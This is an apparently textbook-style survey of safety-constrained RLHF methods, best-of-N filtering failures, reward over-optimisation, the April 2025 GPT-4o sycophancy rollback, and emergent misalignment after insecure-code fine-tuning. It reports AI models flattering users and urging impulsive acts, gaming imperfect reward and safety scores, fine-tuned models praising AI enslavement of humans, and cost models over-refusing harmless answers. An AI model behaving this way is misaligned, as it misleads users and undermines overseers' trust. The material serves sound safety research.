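Developers first train a language model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A gap of 2 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

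average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference distribution.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes each answer the new model gives, works out how many times more likely that answer has become, and averages the logarithms. The penalty keeps the language fluent and makes it harder for the model to exploit errors in the reward. Under the best solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to

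reference probability × e^(r/β).

Suppose the reference model gives dangerous details in one answer out of ten and answers cautiously otherwise, and the detailed answer scores 2 points higher for helpfulness. If the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 1, training raises the share of dangerous answers from 10 to 45 per cent. If β is 0.5, the share rises to 86 per cent. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

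### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a separate limit on harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their crowdworkers ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Agreement between workers was 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

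The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The safety rankings and labels trained a cost model, whose score c is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as c ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, they replaced it with an expected-cost constraint:

maximise average r, subject to average c + d ≤ 0,

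where d is a number the designer sets to make the limit stricter or looser. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the same reason for using an average and list several other methods that do so.

Training maximises r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while average harm is over the limit. Adjusting λ this way can cause the swings described in the previous section. In the example above, suppose c is 1 higher for the dangerous answer than for the cautious one. With β = 1, a λ of 2 brings the dangerous answer's share back to 10 per cent and a λ of 4 lowers it to 1.5 per cent, but no finite λ lowers it to zero.

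Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model even by 2023 standards. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent on a test set that included many prompts written to provoke them. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose, by enough to imply that the trained model would beat the original in about 89 per cent of comparisons. Both results were impressive in 2023, but 2.45 per cent is still one harmful answer in 41, and the figure does not measure how bad those answers were.

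### What an average leaves out

Suppose it were possible to measure the harm from each answer exactly. Two models each answer 10,000 questions.

| Model | Harmful answers | Average harm | Average of worst 1% | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 answers with a harm of 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 answer with a harm of 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

A limit of 0.1 on average harm permits both A and B. If a harm of 1 is a rude remark and a harm of 1,000 is usable help with a weapon, most people would much prefer A. A limit of 5 on CVaR for the worst 1 per cent would exclude B.

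Using a learned model to score harm makes the problem worse in two ways. First, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people judge one answer to be more harmful, not how much more damage it would do. A gap of 5 means 99.3 per cent agreement, whether the worse answer would injure one person or thousands. Second, negative scores let safe answers offset harmful ones. If safe answers score −1 and harmful ones +10, an average limit of zero permits one harmful answer in 11. If training then lowers the score of safe answers to −10, for example by teaching the model to add more warnings, the same limit permits one in two.

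### A safety test before release

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced a method called HC-RLHF that tests the trained model on m prompts it has not seen. It releases the model only if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit,

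where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the required confidence. Otherwise, it returns no model. At 90 per cent confidence, with 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the average has to be at least 0.2 below the limit.

Training also uses a target K × s below the limit, so that the test will rarely reject a model. K is four times the allowance for a training batch plus twice the allowance for the test set. With batches of 64 answers, K would be about 0.69, so the target would be 6.9 below the limit in this example.

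In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, every model passed the test and none actually exceeded the limit. A method that failed 10 per cent of the time would have a 4 per cent chance of producing no failures in 30 trials. In single runs at five different limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. Some of that advantage may come from aiming for a lower harm score, which Safe RLHF could also do with a stricter limit.

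The guarantee is a chance constraint on the average, so it does not limit how harmful the worst answers can be. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and that the measured average is roughly normally distributed. The second assumption can fail when harm is rare and severe. Model B, for example, should fail a limit of 0.05, but there is a 67 per cent chance that none of its 4,000 test answers is harmful. The measured average and standard deviation would then both be zero, and B would pass. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only a known range of costs. For costs between 0 and 1,000, it would add 17 to the measured average, so no model could pass the 0.05 limit.

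Another weakness is that HC-RLHF's limit of zero has no fixed meaning. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a model that added 5 to every score would fit the data equally well.

### Limits on the worst answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with the reference model's. Their method, RAD, ranks each model's answers from least to most costly and compares the two lists position by position. If Q(q) is the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 for the least costly answer to 1 for the most costly, the constraint is

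average over q of w(q) × max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement. The weight w(q) determines which answers count. Equal weights count all of them, and putting all the weight on the last few per cent targets CVaR. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant cancels.

The formula counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose the reference model's costs are 1 for 90 per cent of answers and 5 for the rest, and the new model's costs are 0 and 9 for the same proportions. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9, even though the worst answers are much worse. If all the weight is on the worst 10 per cent, the improvement is zero and the constraint rejects the new model. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee holds only if no position gets worse, and report that deteriorations typically approach zero by the end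 of training.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times under each of seven weightings. The cost model classified 97 per cent of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, as its designers intended. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model.

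The evidence was weaker on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared each version's answers with Safe RLHF's.

| Weighting | Less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Power (weight rises towards the worst answers) | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The CVaR version's lead of about 4 percentage points is smaller than the variation between training runs. The power weighting has a clearer advantage, and equal weighting has none. These figures measure how often one answer was less harmful than another, so they do not show whether RAD prevents the rare, severely harmful answers that motivated it.

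### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed one. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit).

The penalty applies only above the limit, so setting λ higher than necessary does not make the model more cautious than the limit requires. Dai and colleagues had tried seven fixed weights and found all of them inferior to Safe RLHF. But those weights applied to all cost, even within the limit, so a high weight kept reducing helpfulness after the model was safe enough.

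To keep the average within ε of the limit, λ must be at least the largest possible gain in reward divided by ε. Pandit and colleagues give this minimum as R_max/ε for rewards between −R_max and R_max. But the gain can be as large as 2R_max, so the minimum should be 2R_max/ε. If rewards range over 10 units and ε is 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. Their experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the models they trained stay within ε of the limit. The limit also applies only to the average, so individual outputs can exceed it.

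Pandit and colleagues' second change, replacing Safe RLHF's cost model, may matter more. They argue that the old model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They trained the new model on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Of 1,000 answers written by the Safe RLHF model, the old cost model passed 94 and the new one passed 786. Human experts agreed that 714 of those 786 were safe, so the old model had rejected hundreds of harmless answers. The other 72 (9 per cent) were unsafe. Dai and colleagues had found their cost model about 86 per cent accurate on their own data, so different prompts presumably explain part of its poor performance here.

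In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half a win, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 59 per cent of the time on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. But the new cost model classified those answers as safe or unsafe, and CS-RLHF had been trained against the same model.

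### Changing the price without retraining

A developer who wants a different limit can also leave the language model as it is and change how it selects answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes LARA, a method that has the model draft several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. The researchers find λ in advance from 2,000 prompts with 20 drafts each. In theory, average cost never rises as λ rises, so they can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. This avoids the swings that occur when the multiplier is adjusted during training. The table shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model choosing among 20 drafts.

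| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 makes λ ten times as large, so helpfulness hardly affects the choice. As in the heating study, a steep rise in λ is a sign that the limit is almost impossible to meet.

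LARA's selection balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, changing λ had little effect on either rating. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness rose and fell together. Alternatively, λ may have mostly changed features that affect the cost score but not real harm. Choosing the best of many drafts is also subject to the optimiser's curse, which the next section examines.

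All four successors rely on a learned cost model. Du and colleagues do without a separate one by fine-tuning the language model directly on harm comparisons, but errors in those comparisons still affect the result. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training against the worst objective in a stated set, which would make the model robust to errors in the cost score that stay within that set.

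### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI used a different approach for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Its earlier models learned either to answer a question fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail. They asked o3, one of the earlier models, how to ignite a firework material from a distance. It gave full technical details when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was blunter, although both asked for the same information.

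Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with

helpfulness × safety,

both on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by suggesting a useful alternative. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

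| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer, minor violation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| General answer within the policy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

No answer can score above 1 for safety, so extra caution in one answer cannot offset harm in another, as it can when costs may be negative. But the product is still a penalty, and here the minor violation gets a higher reward than the general answer. The reward also never falls below zero, so a catastrophic answer scores no worse than a useless one. Suppose a full answer has a 20 per cent chance of being a severe violation and is otherwise perfectly safe. Its expected reward is 0.8, so training would favour it over the general answer, however much damage the violation could do.

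To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, though these models differ in many other ways too. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. On dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses, safe-completion training made the smaller model safer, and GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3.

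On clearly malicious prompts, the smaller model was about as safe overall as its refusal-trained counterpart, though slightly less safe on requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe answers were more useful by over one point on a four-point scale, because it offered alternatives instead of only refusing.

AI graders produced those results, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90 per cent of the smaller model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for its twin. They found the smaller model's answers more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. The number of answers they rated as clearly unsafe fell by a third, and by half in the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3.

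The remaining errors also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an AI grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the total number of moderately or highly harmful answers fell even more steeply than these percentages. Highly harmful answers still made up 3.7 per cent of its unsafe answers. If 5 per cent of all its answers to such prompts were unsafe, about one in 540 would be highly harmful.

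## Choosing the best answer that passes an imperfect safety filter

The LARA method in the previous section is an example of best-of-N selection, in which a model drafts N answers and returns the one with the best score. LARA only penalises harm, so a helpful enough answer can be returned despite a high harm score. Many developers instead use a safety filter, a second model that rejects any answer it scores as unsafe, however high the reward. The filter puts a hard limit on the safety model's score, which is only a proxy for harm.

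*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a pipeline that samples N answers to a prompt, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. If nothing passes, it returns no answer. It returns an unsafe answer only if the filter passes some unsafe answers, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination, and one of those outscores every safe answer that passed. Drawing more samples doesn't change the filter's accuracy, but it can make an unsafe answer far more likely to outscore the safe ones, which they call amplification.

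### How a 1 per cent error becomes nearly certain

Suppose a share e of the model's answers is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer. One draft avoids this group with probability 1 − e, so N independent drafts all avoid it with probability (1 − e)^N. A single draft from the group is enough to win, so the chance of returning an unsafe answer is

1 − (1 − e)^N.

If each draft has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe and still passing the filter (e = 0.01), the chance that at least one such draft gets through is 1 per cent for one draft, 63 per cent for 100 and 99.3 per cent for 500. Making the filter ten times better (e = 0.001) only delays the problem, because the chance still reaches 63 per cent at 1,000 drafts.

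If all the other answers are safe and pass, this filter is right 99 per cent of the time. The reward model can be almost perfect too, because the unsafe answers need to score only slightly higher than the safe ones to be chosen.

Usually the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlap. Let A(t) be the probability that a draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draft. The pipeline is certain to return an unsafe answer if no safe draft that passed scores above t and at least one unsafe draft does. The chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at least

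(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

for any t. If one draft in 10,000 is safe and scores above t, and one in 500 is unsafe and does so, 1,000 drafts give an unsafe answer at least 78 per cent of the time.

In general, the chance of an unsafe answer approaches 1 if the threshold t can rise with N so that N × A(t) shrinks to zero while N × B(t) grows without limit. This requires scores in the upper tails of the two distributions to become overwhelmingly more common among unsafe answers than among safe ones. The filter's average accuracy doesn't determine whether this happens, because it also depends on how the reward model scores the few unsafe answers that pass. Two equally accurate filters can differ greatly in safety if one passes vague unsafe answers and the other passes detailed ones.

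This failure can occur even if the reward model's errors are not heavy-tailed in the sense of the first section. Normally distributed errors, which are light-tailed, are enough to cause it if their standard deviation is larger for unsafe answers and true rewards stay within a bounded range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that the errors of the reward models it tested looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about the failure described in that paper but not about this one.

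### A simulation with known rewards

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on invented data. Each answer had a 39 per cent chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60 per cent chance of being rejected. Safe answers had a true reward of 0.8, and unsafe answers that passed had a true reward of 0.2. The learned reward was the true reward plus normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

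A safe answer needs an error of four standard deviations to score above 1.6, but an unsafe one needs only 1.4 standard deviations. Among drafts that pass the filter and score above 1.6, unsafe answers are therefore about 65 times as common as safe ones, even though safe answers are 39 times as common among all drafts that pass. Increasing the number of drafts from one to 8,192 raised the share of returned answers that were unsafe from 2.3 to 99.96 per cent and lowered the average true reward from 0.786 to 0.200.

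Picking at random among the drafts that passed the filter kept the unsafe rate near its starting level, so the reward ranking caused the rise. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups a noise level of 0.2, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 drafts. More sampling can therefore make the same pipeline safer or more dangerous, depending on the tails.

### The language-model experiment

The main experiment used 714 harmful requests from three public collections, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, passed answers that it scored at least 0.95 for safety. The Beaver reward model from Safe RLHF ranked those that passed, and HarmBench's classifier was used to check whether they were really unsafe. Wachi and colleagues then repeated the test with a different reward model,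 Skywork, and separately with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma.

| Filter and reward model | Drafts | Unsafe answers returned | No safe draft passed | Unsafe draft outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
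| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The percentages exclude cases in which nothing passed, and the last two columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. They show that with more drafts, at least one safe answer is more likely to pass, but an unsafe one is also more likely to pass and outscore it. With Beaver, the second effect was larger. GPT-5 mini's combined ratings of safety and usefulness also fell as N grew, even though Beaver's own scores kept rising.

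The ShieldGemma result is in the same direction but weaker, because the rise of 2.7 percentage points is not much larger than the standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3. Its figures imply that safe and unsafe drafts both passed for only about 39 per cent of prompts, and that the reward model chose an unsafe one in 35 per cent of those cases. For about 60 per cent of prompts, no unsafe draft passed, so no reward model could have picked one.

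These rates are for deliberately harmful requests, so they would presumably be much lower for ordinary questions. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and its labels don't measure how much damage an answer could do.

### Why the second reward model reversed the trend

The Beaver and Skywork runs used the same drafts, filter decisions and safety labels, and differed only in how they ranked the answers, so the ranking must explain the reversal. Among the answers that passed the filter, unsafe ones were more likely than safe ones to get very high Beaver scores, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from more drafts favoured unsafe answers. The opposite was true of Skywork scores, so more drafts favoured safe answers.

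This is probably due largely to how Beaver's developers trained its reward model. Safe RLHF uses a separate cost model to measure harm, so the Beaver reward model learns only from judgements of helpfulness. A detailed answer to a harmful request can seem more helpful than a refusal. Chittepu and colleagues trained a reward model in the same way and found that choosing drafts by its score alone produced highly harmful answers. The Beaver pipeline replaces the cost model with a filter, so an unsafe answer that passes the filter receives no further penalty. A developer could avoid this by using a reward model that also penalises harm.

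Skywork's advantage is reliable only over the range tested. Its unsafe rate falls as the number of drafts increases to 256, but could rise with more drafts if the highest-scoring answers are unsafe.

### The same effect in simulated robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in robots that handle objects near obstacles and simulated human hands. A robot-control model generated up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions, such as noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in objects' positions.

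One selection rule kept only the sequences predicted to be safe and chose the one that made the most progress on the task. When Khattar and colleagues applied it to the same set of saved decisions, it chose an unsafe sequence 95 times when given five candidates per decision and 161 times when given 75. Some of this increase may be because the counts leave out decisions in which no candidate was predicted to be safe, which are more common with five candidates.

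In the full test, which used a weighted sum of safety and progress, more candidates still helped slightly on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of prediction error, going from one candidate to 75 lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With perfect predictions, it fell to 4.5 per cent, so the errors removed about four-fifths of the safety benefit. Extra candidates did harm in some groups of tasks. In one group involving human hands, violations rose from five to nine runs out of 50 between 30 and 75 candidates, but Khattar and colleagues chose that group because it showed the effect clearly.

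### Limiting how far selection can go

A designer can limit amplification by keeping the final choice close to the filtered reference distribution, which is what random selection among the passing answers would produce. Wachi and colleagues call this coverage control. They measure the departure with χ², as Laidlaw and colleagues did in the insulin simulations. If a share k of the filtered distribution is unsafe and the departure is D, the unsafe share after selection differs from k by at most

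√(D × k × (1 − k)).

With k = 0.025 and D = 0.1, the unsafe share can't exceed 7.4 per cent, however many drafts the model writes. Plain selection has no such ceiling, because its D grows with the number of answers that pass. Choosing the best of 256 gives a D of about 127, which makes the bound useless.

The specific method, constrained pessimistic sampling or cPes, adapts an approach from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, to the filtered distribution. It first clips the reward scores to a fixed range, then gives each passing answer the weight

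max(0, (r − λ) / β),

where r is the clipped score, β sets the caution, and λ takes whatever value makes the average weight 1. The chance of returning an answer is proportional to its weight. For example, if four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β is 1, then λ is 2/3 and the chances are 0, 8, 33 and 58 per cent. Plain selection would return the last answer every time.

No weight can exceed 1 + (range of scores)/β. In the invented-data test, the range was 4 and β was 1, so no answer could become more than five times as likely as under random selection. (Quantilizers, which a later section covers, cap the likelihood of each option in a similar way.) About 2.5 per cent of the filtered distribution was unsafe, so the final unsafe rate could not exceed 12.5 per cent. For cPes, this calculation always gives a tighter limit than the square-root formula, unless both limits are 100 per cent or more.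 The measured rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent at every N. Lowering β to 0.02 brought much of the problem back, with a rate of 15.2 per cent at 8,192 drafts.

Coverage control can't remove the unsafe answers that the filter has passed, because it has no information about which ones they are. Even with no departure, the pipeline returns an unsafe answer with probability k. Lowering k requires a better filter, or a stricter threshold that rejects a larger share of the unsafe answers than of the safe ones.

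cPes can also do worse than simply taking the highest-scoring answer. With Skywork and 256 drafts, 8.7 per cent of the answers from cPes were unsafe, compared with 6.8 per cent from taking the highest score. cPes protects against reward models that often give their highest scores to unsafe answers. Skywork's highest scores tended to go to safe answers, so moving some of the probability to lower-scoring ones made the results less safe.

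Khattar and colleagues tried a softer rule, which favours high-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the top one. When they chose the rule's strength separately for each kind of error, violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent, from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent and from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. No single strength was best for every kind of error, so a designer would need test data with reliable safety labels to choose one.

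The guarantees for cPes assume that the drafts are independent and that the filter checks each one once. They don't cover an agent that revises its answer after seeing the filter's score, or a search that builds on its most promising partial answers. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods could amplify filter errors more, but they did not test this.

### Over-optimised rewards before filters

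Researchers had already measured what best-of-N selection does when there is no filter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold reward was close to

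d(a − bd) for best-of-N selection, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method.

For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N, so if the peak came at 100 drafts, the gain would not disappear until about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

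*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best answer can grow with √N times the reward model's typical error. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the quality of answers chosen by best-of-N selection still rose and then fell as N grew, but subtracting a penalty for unusual answers let it keep improving.

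In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as N, the number of drafts, grows. They use it to find the best N from a sample of answers with known quality. But the theorem can't hold for every reward model. If answers are good only when their proxy scores fall in the middle 40 per cent, or between the top 0.2 and the top 0.05 per cent, the chance of returning a good answer is 40 per cent for one draft, 3 per cent for 20 and 47 per cent for 1,000. It then falls towards zero as N grows further. A developer who tests a few values of N therefore can't assume that the trend continues beyond them.

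More preference data allows more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts. The square root of log M fitted the best gains well, but log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. If the square-root form is right, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

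## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and how far small training errors spread

The over-optimised reward models in the previous section misled optimisers in experiments. A similar problem occurred in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

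OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the model's answers as overly supportive but insincere. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw possible risks to users' mental health because it had realised that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

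### How the reward changed

When OpenAI updates a model through reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals help determine how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

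Neither account gives the formula for combining the signals, but a weighted sum shows how a small change could have a large effect. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × primary score + w × user rating,

and each unit of flattery lowers the primary score by 1 and raises the user rating by 3. Each unit then changes the total by 4w − 1. If w is 0.24, flattery costs 0.04 per unit and training discourages it. If w is 0.26, flattery earns 0.04 per unit and training encourages as much of it as the rest of the process allows. The change would be gradual if the primary score fell faster as flattery increased.

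Several changes together can also cause a problem that none of them causes alone. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them. Suppose the old training subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery, and each of three changes reduces that penalty by 0.4. With any two changes, a unit of flattery still loses 0.2 points, but with all three it gains 0.2. Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model could reveal this. OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

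### Why testing did not stop the release

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Its tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. The company therefore had to weigh good measurements against some testers' unease, and it launched the update because trial users had responded well.

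The trial was poorly suited to catching this error because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If users' liking for agreeable answers had distorted the training signal, that same liking would have improved the trial results too. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were more valuable than they seemed because they did not depend on the same ratings.

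The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring and reversal worked quickly here, but they protect users much less when a single answer can do serious and permanent damage.

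OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These changes made good behaviour a condition of release, whereas OpenAI could previously trade it against user approval.

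### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI was definite about the dates, the new reward signal, the test results and its reason for launching, but much less certain about the cause. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In its first account, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

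Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also leave out the weights, the nature of the primary signal, the size of the user trial and any count of people harmed. The incident is good evidence that reasonable-looking changes can combine badly and that tests based on approval can miss the problem, but it doesn't show how small a change in the weights was enough to cause it.

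### Training on insecure code

The flattery was close to what the user ratings probably rewarded, but training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it.

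The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks. In reply to harmless questions, it also produced claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. On selected questions unrelated to coding, another model classified 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

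Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. A third group of models learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the data had asked for it, for example to teach a class. These models stayed largely well behaved, so the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to imply.

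That last comparison now looks less clear-cut. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it with GPT-4.1 and worded the test questions like the classroom requests in the training data. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time on these questions and close to zero on the ordinary ones. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models better behaved.

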